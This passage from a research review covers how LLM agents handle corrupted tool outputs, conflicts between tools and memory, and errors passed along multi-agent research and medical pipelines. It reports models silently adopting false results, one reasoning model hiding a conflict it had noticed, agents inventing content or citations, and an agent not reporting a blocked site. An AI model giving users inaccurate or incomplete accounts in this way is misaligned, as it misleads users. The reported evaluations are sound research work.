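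Yang and colleagues then gave some of the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer roughly half the time, and did so on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the result shows that larger models do this too.

Model families also differ in how often they repeat a wrong tool output. In another test, the models solved arithmetic problems by running code, and the researchers altered every number the code printed. GPT-5.4 nano could solve 93.6% of the problems unaided, yet it gave the altered result on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is about equally good at the arithmetic, did so on only 7.1%. So a model can learn to check a tool's output, though the study doesn't show what in Gemini's training made the difference.

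Agents on longer tasks have the same weakness. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents that completed 92% to 99% of tasks when their tools worked correctly. Corrupting the tool results lowered that rate by 26 to 39 percentage points.

### Calling a tool and then ignoring it

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for the opposite mistake, using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model would probably remember. The right answer is always the tool's value. The other 250 need no tool.

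Soni counted how often each of 19 models called the tool and then didn't use what it returned. The rate ranged from 0.67% for two Qwen models to 30.43% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was below 6% for all but two models, both from the Llama 3.1 family.

These rates use all 750 tasks as the denominator, including those in which the model never called the tool. Llama 3.1 8B skipped the call in 20.64% of tasks, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received. Most of the other models failed much more often by skipping the call than by ignoring the result. Even Grok 4.3, the best model overall, skipped it in 11.80% of tasks.

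Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen2.5 7B ignored results in 5.11% of tasks, far less often than the Llama model of similar size and less often than Llama 3.1 70B, which ignored them in 11.17%.

MemToC and ToolFailBench grade models in opposite ways in nearly the same situation, where a tool returns a believable value that conflicts with the model's memory. A model that keeps its own answer gets credit in MemToC's wrong-tool cases but counts as a failure in ToolFailBench. A model that always accepted tool output would do very well at using results in Soni's test but would keep none of its right answers in MemToC.

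*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) did not find that models usually favor tool output over memory. The researchers asked seven older models each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions, and a small Llama model's differed on 83.2%. The researchers then showed each model its two answers and asked it to resolve the conflict.

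GPT-4o wrongly chose the answer from memory 41.9% of the time when only the tool-based answer was right, and wrongly chose the tool-based answer 41.7% of the time when only memory was right. It showed no preference for either source and did little better than chance. Seeing both answers side by side may have removed the usual tendency to favour the tool.

The models also operated the tools themselves, so a wrong tool-based answer could come from a model misusing a working tool. Cheng and colleagues report an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but their figures for the seven models average 39.9%, so the paper's summary figures need some care.

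In mathematics, models often follow their own reasoning rather than a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 solutions by models that could run code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's output, and in more than half of the conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. A model that has just worked through a proof has better grounds for overruling a tool than one that vaguely remembers an actor's name, but it may also have written the faulty code.

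### Why the same model trusts one result and rejects another

Plausibility makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of false answer in the search test. The table gives an example of each for a question about the chancellor of Germany, along with its average rate over all questions and models.

| False answer in the search results | How often models adopted this kind of answer |
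|---|---|
| Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Teslan Fengrave, an invented person | 36.9% |
| 11, the answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |

A model can reject "11" because a number can't be a chancellor. It can't rule out Teslan Fengrave as easily, because someone it has never heard of could have taken office since its training ended. Scholz is the hardest to reject because he did hold the job.

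For similar reasons, the models adopted false answers more often on subjects where the facts change quickly. Relying on search results is usually right for such subjects, because memory goes out of date. But the models also gave up correct answers to questions whose answers never change. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered results, several named Albert II instead.

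In arithmetic, models accepted a wrong number more readily if it had the right sign. They adopted about half of these errors even on problems they could solve without the tool. A negative result for a sum of positive numbers is easy to catch, but catching one that is 20% too high requires redoing the sum.

The task also matters. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models passages that agreed with their knowledge, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

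When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The model mixed the passage with its memory under both instructions. But contradictions had little effect on any of the models when they only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

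This result supports asking a model to state plainly what a tool returned before asking it to judge that output. But Sun and colleagues used passages in the prompt, and models can treat the same information differently when it comes from a tool. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, six models adopted 40.2% of the altered results when they ran the code themselves, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call. Even so, a model that passes a test with misleading documents may still accept wrong results from a broken calculator.

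### Stating the disagreement in the answer

An aggregator doesn't have to choose silently. For the question about Colonel Potter, it could write:

> The actor database lists McLean Stevenson. I think that is a mistake, because I recall Harry Morgan in the role.

This reports the tool's output faithfully, gives the right answer and tells the user what to check. If the model's memory were wrong instead, the user would still have the tool's answer.

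People seem to prefer being told when sources disagree. In MemToC, two annotators chose the best action in 100 conflict scenarios without knowing which source was right. They generally preferred an answer that stated the disagreement to one that silently picked a source. When neither source was right, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, so a test with ordinary users would be more convincing.

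The models almost never warned the user that a tool's output conflicted with their own knowledge. Annotators read 120 replies to wrong tool outputs, and none mentioned such a conflict. The instructions neither asked for a warning nor forbade one. In Yang and colleagues' search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result warned the user. The rate was 1.5% without Muse, which warned far more often than the other models.

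When the larger Qwen reasoning model adopted an altered arithmetic result, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the right value 64.2% of the time, but its answer gave the user the wrong number without comment.

Like the status line, a warning whenever the two sources differ could produce many false alarms. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the model's memory 80%, the tool would be right in 79% of the cases that triggered a warning. It would be better to warn only when the model has a strong reason to doubt the tool, such as getting a different result when it redoes a calculation.

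Instructions to disclose conflicts have had mixed results. Varlamov and colleagues told models to state any discrepancy and to answer "UNKNOWN" if they couldn't tell which side was right. Llama then followed a correct tool in only 24% of cases, down from 88%. Because the instruction also allowed models to decline, the drop doesn't show that disclosure alone does harm.

Yang and colleagues told six models to report conflicts and explain their final answer, but this lowered the rate at which the models adopted false search results only from 75.4% to 72.0%. Telling the models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls worked better for arithmetic, where the adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 30.4% without reducing accuracy when the tool worked correctly. The search rate fell only to 70.0%.

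### When two tools disagree

Suppose a stock database returns 12 chairs and a program that counts chairs in a warehouse photo returns 9. The model has no knowledge of the warehouse to help it decide which count is right, and two conflicting sources can't form a majority. Some chairs might be hidden behind a pillar in the photo.

Liu and colleagues include conflicts of this kind in AgentAbstain. Their grading rules require the agent to tell the user that the sources disagree, and an agent that silently picks one fails. If the user only wanted information, reporting the conflict clearly is enough. If the user wanted the agent to act, for example by ordering more chairs, the agent should stop and explain the conflict before acting.

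There is less evidence on how models choose between two supplied sources than on how they choose between a tool's output and their own memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar conflict, between an agent's stored notes about a user and the developer's written procedures, in 1,383 scored runs. The agent followed the procedure between 28% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the type of conflict.

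Some of this variation makes sense. Two Llama models usually followed the developer's procedure on facts and steps but the user's preferences on format. When a procedure required an irreversible action that the user's notes forbade, GPT-OSS-20B followed the notes 72% of the time, usually by declining to act. These conflicts are partly about who has the authority to decide, so checking which source is correct wouldn't settle them.

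Components can disagree fairly often even when they all run the same model. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up how real events had turned out and disagreed on 131 of 1,499 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker and overruled the majority in 26% of those cases.

A developer can settle some conflicts in advance, for example by giving the task tracker priority on due dates and the specification priority on who owns a feature. For the chair count, the better source depends on whether anyone has updated the database since the last delivery and whether the photo shows the whole room. If each tool returned the time and coverage of its reading, the model could give both counts and a reason to prefer one.

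## How errors travel through several agents to the final answer

In larger systems, the orchestrator, which writes the answer, may never see a tool's output. Subordinate agents run the tools, and the orchestrator reads only their notes. Two or three models may reword a mistake before it reaches the user.

The right fix depends on where the errors begin. If most begin in the components, developers should check tool results and use better models for the subordinate agents. If most begin when the orchestrator combines the notes, better components won't help much. There is evidence for both sources, and for a third, the messages that agents send each other.

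### Lost claims and repeated mistakes

If a claim has a 95% chance of passing through each of five hand-offs intact, its chance of passing through all five intact is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

This assumes that the hand-offs are independent and that every claim is equally easy to lose. Suppose instead that 90% of claims always survive and the other 10% have a 50% chance at each hand-off. On average, 95% of claims still survive the first hand-off, but about 90% now survive all five (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵), because the fragile ones are mostly lost early.

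One mistake can also cause several. If a subordinate agent writes one wrong note and the orchestrator uses it in four sentences, the report contains four errors, and correcting the note would fix them all.

Real losses don't follow a constant rate. In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, each edit started a new session, so the model had the documents but no memory of earlier steps. After one round, an edit and its reversal, GPT-5.4 had preserved 94.3% of the content. Ten rounds at that rate would leave about 56%, but the model kept 71.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives 72%, compared with the actual 80.9%.

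A few rounds in which the score fell by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had at least one such round in 55% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. Many documents therefore stayed fairly intact while others lost a large part at once, so the average loss per step is a poor guide to what will happen to any one document.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice because the number of rows or sections stays correct. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 did worse at splitting and merging documents than at making local changes, which is a concern for orchestrators because they routinely split and merge. GPT-5.4's final score was also 6.3 points higher without irrelevant documents.

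In *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) model how errors build up and prove that total distortion grows linearly with the number of tool calls. They conclude that returning to the source data about every nine steps is enough to control the distortion.

### Testing one agent against what it read

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on where errors begin. It examines Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In each system, a searcher condenses web pages, researcher agents write notes from what they find, and an orchestrator produces the report.

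The method tests each agent only against its own inputs. It assumes those inputs are true and correctly cited, so an agent that faithfully repeats another agent's mistake passes the test.

For each sentence, a judge model first looks for passages in the inputs that support it. If these passages don't fully support the sentence, it contains invented content, which the paper calls a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge sets aside any passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest are still enough. Finally, it checks whether the sentence has the citations it needs. The first check that fails determines the label.

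Suppose an orchestrator reads in a note that the warehouse holds 12 chairs, according to the stock list, and that the office holds 30, according to the office inventory. It also reads that most of the chairs are red, with no source given. The table shows how the orchestrator could make each kind of error.

| Error | The orchestrator writes | It cites |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The warehouse holds 15 chairs. | The stock list |
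| Reliance on an uncited input | Most of the chairs are red. | The stock list |
| Missing citation | The warehouse holds 12 chairs. | Nothing |
| Incomplete citation | The company has 42 chairs. | The stock list |

An agent can add content that is missing from its inputs but still true. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator described a Japanese study of food safety using details that none of its inputs contained. Some of those details appear in the article it cited, so they may have come from the model's training data.

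The judge chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

### Following a sentence back to its source

To trace errors in a finished report, Hirsch and colleagues first find the sentences that need a citation but whose cited pages don't support them. They test the orchestrator on each one. If the orchestrator fails, they attribute the error to it and stop. If it passes, they find the note that supports the sentence and test the agent that wrote the note. They continue until an agent fails or they reach a web page.

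One error began in a search service that AI-Q uses. Its summary of several pages included a claim, found in none of them, that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to the pages. The orchestrator, following its notes accurately, then wrote that there were plans to put the data into shared databases and kept the links, so the reader saw a false claim with citations to real articles.

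In another chain, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a Google computing cluster, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about "scheduled bounds on node pools". An engineer who tried the invented commands would soon have found the mistake, but the orchestrator's version gave a reader much less to check.

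### One page or several

Hirsch and colleagues also measured how often each agent made mistakes, including mistakes that didn't reach the final report. For each of 20 research questions, they sampled up to 10 sentences per agent. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with a mistake.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
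| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while most agents that combined sources made many. This may be partly because an agent that reads only one page can't cite the wrong one.

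A weak model can also make a fairly safe task, such as writing a one-page summary, much more error-prone. TrajectoryKit's one-page summaries had far more mistakes than MS-Agent's. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for every role, while MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano for its summaries.

Two of the systems also used their strongest models at the end of the chain. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researchers on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. MS-Agent used GPT-5 as orchestrator and GPT-5 mini for notes and chapters. Their orchestrators may have made fewer mistakes because of the model, the role or both. Separating the two effects would require running one system with the same strong model in every role.

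### Why AI-Q's orchestrator gets most of the blame

In AI-Q, the orchestrator made errors in 30.9% of its sentences and the researcher in 70.8% of its own. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher.

This is mainly because the orchestrator writes the report, so all its mistakes reach the reader. A researcher's mistake reaches the reader only if the orchestrator uses that part of the researcher's note. Of every 100 report sentences that needed a citation, about 41 lacked adequate support. If each is counted once, roughly 35 trace to the orchestrator and 6 to the researcher.

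The cited pages supported the other 59 sentences, which is surprising because most of the researcher's sentences failed their own test. The orchestrator may have picked the better parts of the notes. Some notes may also have gone beyond the extracts the researcher had read but happened to match the full web page. The study doesn't show how much each contributed.

The tracing method is also biased towards blaming the orchestrator, because it starts at the end of the chain and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it but drops the citation, the method records the orchestrator's missing citation and stops before checking the researcher's note.

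Of the 200 errors traced to the orchestrator, about 140 involved citations. The researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, and 79% of those errors were invented content, so about 56% of the sampled sentences contained something invented. If the notes behind the 140 sentences with citation errors were typical, about 78 of those sentences would also contain something the researcher had made up. The true number is probably lower, since most of the properly cited sentences were accurate when checked, but the tracing can't rule out 78.

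The same rule explains why the search attributed 100% of TrajectoryKit's errors to the orchestrator. The orchestrator failed on 92.5% of its own sentences, so the search rarely went past it. In MS-Agent, the search attributed 52.6% of the errors to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter, which drafts the chapters.

### Missing citations and invented content

Invented content made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, and the rest were problems with citations. It made up only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's reports but 95% of those in TrajectoryKit's, where it was often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't state it.

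Some of these errors do much more harm than others. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator correctly paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the citation, which left the reader with a true statement that was harder to check. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited a note's internal identifier, which means nothing to a reader. A developer could probably fix this without changing the model, by having a program replace the identifier with the web sources listed in the note.

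The claim that most errors begin at the orchestrator holds mainly for citations. In AI-Q, about 60 cases of invented content were traced to the orchestrator and 13 to the researcher, but undetected mistakes in the notes could change this comparison more than any other.

### Two repairs to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately. The first gave the orchestrator the extracts that the researchers' notes were based on, instead of the notes themselves. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without a citation.

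They tested both on 50 questions. In the table, recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are adequately supported by the pages they cite. Precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
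| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both raised recall by about five points, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The rise in precision from using extracts is larger relative to its uncertainty.

Removing the notes barely changed the quality score, which suggests that the researchers' prose added little that the orchestrator could use. That may be because a small model wrote it. A stronger researcher might make connections between pages that the extracts alone wouldn't show.

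With the added instruction, missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, because incomplete citations and reliance on uncited inputs together rose from 22% to 47%. Telling a model to cite its sources seems to help it add citations more than it helps it choose the right ones.

### When the agent answers the wrong question

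An orchestrator can also cause an error before any results come back, by sending a component the wrong request. The component may then answer that request well without answering the user's question.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested this with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medicine and shopping. After a model wrote its first tool call, the test program changed one value in it, such as London to Manchester. The tool worked normally and returned Manchester's weather. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

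Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed its calls without an error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for the agents to notice that they had the wrong city's weather and try again. Checking the format of a call wouldn't catch this error, because Manchester is a valid city, so a program would have to compare the call with the user's request.

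Two models seemed almost unaffected by the altered values, but only because they usually had no tool output to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and about 95% of its answers were wrong with or without the change. GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote calls that failed or never ran. A test that measured only how much the altered value worsened the answers would have ranked both models as robust.

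The software that handled the models' tool requests caused some of their invented answers. In 462 of the 469 runs where no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool.

All seven models are old, and the program didn't show them the exact format of each tool's inputs, which caused many failed calls. So the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. An earlier version of the paper gave a probability of about 0.62 that an error would spread to the answer, but Gurram withdrew it after finding that the scoring didn't measure this.

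Orchestrators make similar changes even when no one tampers with their requests. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one case, the book was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked its subordinate agent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the book.

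GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work a title referred to. Only 4% to 6% of these guesses were right for books published after its training data ended. The guesses were much more reliable for older books, where they can help a search, so a rule against adding anything would also block useful guesses.

Testing each agent against its inputs could miss an error in the question the orchestrator sends to a subordinate agent. The subordinate agent's answer can still match what it found, and the orchestrator's answer can still match what it received.

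### Failures the orchestrator never hears about

Stojanovska and colleagues compared an orchestrator that delegated to subordinate agents with a single agent that searched the web itself. The orchestrator and its subordinate agents ran on the same model, but the orchestrator received only the subordinate agents' final replies.

For facts from before the models' training data ended, a single agent and an orchestrator that had to delegate both averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator 66%. The largest gap was for GPT-5 on economic growth figures for 2025, where accuracy fell from 89% when it worked alone to 35% when it had to delegate. But Qwen, the weakest of the four models when working alone, did better in six of eight conditions when it had to delegate.

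When a website refused access, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but an orchestrator may receive only an answer, or a reply that doesn't mention the refusal. In one case, the orchestrator told its agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The agent didn't report the block, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

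The comparison isn't entirely even. A single agent looking up five books could divide 10 searches and 15 page visits among them as it liked. Each subordinate agent had two searches and three visits, although the orchestrator could delegate a question again. The single agent could therefore put more effort into a difficult book, which may account for some of its advantage.

Asking the subordinate agents to report inaccessible pages helped only GPT-5. When delegation was compulsory, its accuracy on the growth figures rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. These reports helped much less than the status line did in the tests of failed tools, but those tests measured whether the model told the user the truth about a failure. Here the orchestrator had to use the report to find the answer another way.

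Orchestrators could also lose a correct answer by rejecting it. In one case, an agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer and gave the year as 2022. Orchestrators challenged correct answers only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. They more often sent the question out again, which wasted effort but didn't necessarily produce an error.

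### A missing field name

Information can be lost when one agent instructs another, as well as when an agent reports back. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for business tasks such as checking contracts. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated client and then told a coding agent what to build. The coding agent saw only the orchestrator's messages and any files already in the workspace.

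The finished program had to read attached documents from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this name, but in one case it told the coding agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three other names, so the program never read the contract it was supposed to check.

The field name went missing in this way in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). Among the 126 builds that involved attachments, the rate was 23%. Srivastava and colleagues chose the field name because they could search for it in the code. They couldn't count lost business rules or client preferences by searching, so the total loss was probably larger.

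The rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 attachment builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4, and gpt-oss-120b in 8. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent could read the specification and write the code, neither failed to read an attachment.

In the contract-checking task, builds that had lost the name averaged 0.18, while the others averaged 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often and probably also wrote worse programs, so the missing name may not explain the whole difference.

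### Old notes and shared histories

A subordinate agent can also receive information that was once correct but is now outdated. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models with notes containing an outdated conclusion. The stronger models usually ignored it when they also had a current note. Without the current note, all the models usually followed the outdated one, doing so 69% to 97% of the time, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points.

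One remedy is to pass the whole record by reference, as some systems do with large tool outputs, so that no agent has to decide in advance what the next one will need. In an example from *Harness as a Language* (2026), an agent had handed its work to a new copy of itself 65 times, and each copy could search everything its predecessors had seen. When a question came up about earlier lectures, the agent searched that history, found all the relevant lectures and answered correctly on its next turn. In a comparison system, agents had to copy out what they wanted to pass on. That system had already lost the information and didn't search for it in any run.

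## Whether probabilities and doubts survive the summary

A hand-off can preserve a finding but lose how certain it was. Specialist models often attach a number to a finding, such as a 60% chance of a mutation, and the aggregator has to turn it into a sentence. If the aggregator weighs the outputs itself, it needs to judge how reliable such numbers are. A side channel, or a requirement that the aggregator state each output, would let the user see the numbers. But even the exact numbers may not be enough to combine two results.

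### What two reports of 0.8 add up to

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before an X-ray, and two image classifiers each put the chance at 80% based on the X-ray. The odds start at 1 to 1, and each classifier's evidence alone raises them to 4 to 1.

If the two classifiers' results are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Independent here means that among patients with pneumonia, and among those without it, one classifier's result doesn't help predict the other's. If both classifiers reacted to the same shadow in the same way, the second adds no information and the combined probability is still 0.8. The aggregator receives "0.8" and "0.8" in both cases.

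The starting probability matters too. If it was 20%, two independent reports of 0.8 combine to 0.98. If it was already 80%, neither classifier has found any evidence and the combined probability is 0.8. For n reports p₁ to pₙ that are independent in this sense, and a starting probability p₀, the rule is

L(combined) = L(p₁) + … + L(pₙ) − (n − 1) × L(p₀)

where L(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each report already includes the starting probability, so the subtraction makes sure it counts only once.

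### Reporting loss

Independence isn't always a safe assumption, and without it probabilities can lose all the relevant information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it sees. Both reports are accurate, but combining them doesn't help determine whether the connectors match, whereas exchanging the connector types would.

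Their measure of this, reporting loss, is based on log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome. A certain and correct forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.693. Reporting loss is the lowest average log loss achievable from the agents' exact probabilities, minus the lowest achievable from all their evidence. Both calculations also include any information the agents share.

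For the connectors, the reporting loss is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693. The reporting loss is zero when the agents' private evidence is independent given the truth and the shared information, because the rule above, with p₀ as the probability based on the shared information alone, then recovers the exact answer. In a test with three private sensors and one fairly reliable inspection that every agent could see, skipping the subtraction counted the inspection three times and raised the log loss from 0.398 to 0.638.

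### The message or the reader

Reporting loss is calculated as if the senders and the reader were perfect. To measure how much error real models add, Chu and Shen also gave the same model all the evidence directly. If it still answered wrongly, the message had not caused the error.

In one task, one agent knew what an order required and another knew the product's specifications, including connector, capacity and temperature rating. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

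| What the final step received | Correct | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' probabilities, combined by the rule | 44 of 60 | The message, since the probabilities were exact |
| Facts the agents sent in turn, under a tight length limit | 53 of 60 | The message, since every wrong case lacked a needed fact |
| All the facts | 60 of 60 | No errors |

A lookup task gave the opposite result. The model received the complete 1,024-row table in a compact code but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When it had more room to reason about the same messages, it answered all 25, so the three errors came entirely from how it used the information.

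The researchers also built nine versions of a sensor task with different reporting losses. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the extra log loss from exchanging only probabilities was within 0.020 of the theoretical figure in all nine, so nearly all of that loss came from the message. The 9-billion-parameter model had a log loss between 0.455 and 0.543 in three versions where the lowest achievable was 0.300, even when given all the evidence. Some of the probabilities it reported were also wrong.

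These tasks are artificial, and some were designed so that the facts matter only in combination. A program also combined the probabilities by the correct rule, an advantage most aggregators lack. An image classifier's evidence is also harder to report than a connector type. The classifier could send the region of the image it relied on and how common the condition was in its training data, which would at least help with the overlap and the starting probability.

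### Evidence that partly overlaps

Most real sources are neither fully independent nor identical. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what several reports from one source are worth at different levels of overlap. Suppose three such reports agree and each is right 65% of the time. From a starting probability of 50%, their weights give these results:

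| Correlation between the reports' errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

They then gave four models six reports from two sources and told the models the reliability and the correlation. They tested a common remedy for double counting, which is to tell the model to count each source only once.

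When the errors were uncorrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044. Following the rule produces almost exactly that much error by itself, which implies that both models had been nearly perfect without it. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction made answers worse when the errors were uncorrelated and better when the reports were exact copies.

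So the strongest models can combine overlapping evidence if someone tells them how much it overlaps. Tools rarely supply that information, but a developer could estimate the overlap by running the tools on cases with known answers and put the estimate in the prompt. This seems more promising than a general instruction to discount repeated sources.

Without such estimates, even a rough check can help. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that multiplies the odds of an event by a number for each relevant factor. A check for independence merged correlated factors in 43% of the events. Without the check, the forecasts for those events were more overconfident and less accurate.

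### Specialist models in medicine

Medical agents often run several image models on one scan, so the models' evidence overlaps heavily. *MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to read the outputs of specialist chest X-ray models. One gives a percentage for each of 18 conditions, one writes a report and two answer questions. Others outline organs or locate a named finding.

Some of these models were also trained on the same public image datasets, which adds to the overlap. GPT-4o has no figure for the size of that overlap.

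Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built a cancer agent on GPT-4 that uses a wider range of sources. Three models examine tissue slides for genetic changes and return a yes-or-no label with a percentage. The segmentation model MedSAM outlines tumours on scans so the agent can compare their areas. GPT-4's vision model writes radiology reports, and the OncoKB database supplies evidence on treatments for mutations. The review *Precision oncology* describes this as the only study with direct evidence on truly autonomous agents in cancer care.

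In *EATS*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to MedRAX that uses six of the same tools with newer language models, including GPT-5.5. They gave it a memory of how useful each tool had been in similar cases, which raised its scores above those of MedRAX.

### What the medical scores cover

Four clinicians graded the cancer agent's answers on 20 fictional patients. The agent made 56 of the 64 necessary tool calls, and 223 of its 245 statements were correct. It covered 95 of the 109 points the experts expected (87.2%), while GPT-4 without tools covered 30.3%.

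The clinicians also checked 257 citations and found that 194 matched the passage cited. This check measures faithfulness only to medical guidelines and similar documents. Ferber and colleagues did not separately score whether the answers reported the mutation percentages and tumour measurements accurately.

MedRAX answered 63.1% of 2,500 six-choice questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone. A program extracted only the chosen letter for scoring, so misquoting every tool in the explanation would not have lowered the score. On a set of questions about matching images to text, MedRAX scored 52.6%, lower than the 59.0% that CheXagent, one of its tools, scored by itself. Guessing would score 50%.

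EATS does rate fidelity, in a limited way. After each case, the same language model judges whether its reasoning used each tool's output properly. The system averages this rating with four others and uses the result to guide later choices of tool. One of those four is higher when a tool's output agrees with the final answer, so a correct tool that the agent wrongly overruled would get a lower rating. The main results are still based on answer accuracy and the findings in generated reports.

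No one appears to have directly measured how often a medical agent's answer preserves the probabilities its specialist models return. One of MedRAX's own demonstrations suggests that this is worth measuring. The classifier gave probabilities of 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). In its answer to the user, the agent reported that the X-ray showed "clear signs of pleural effusion" and gave neither percentage.

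The user had asked only about the main disease, so leaving out the second finding is defensible. The word "clear" is harder to defend, because a classifier can give a high score to a faint shadow. HuggingGPT, by contrast, printed percentages, but one of them matched none of its models' outputs.

### When a specialist model errs

In one of the MedRAX cases, LLaVA-Med misidentified a tube in the patient's chest. The agent, which also had other tools' outputs, correctly identified it as a chest tube. Fallahpour and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and they acknowledge that the agent sometimes struggles when tools contradict each other and has no robust way to quantify uncertainty. They don't report how often it accepts the wrong tool's output.

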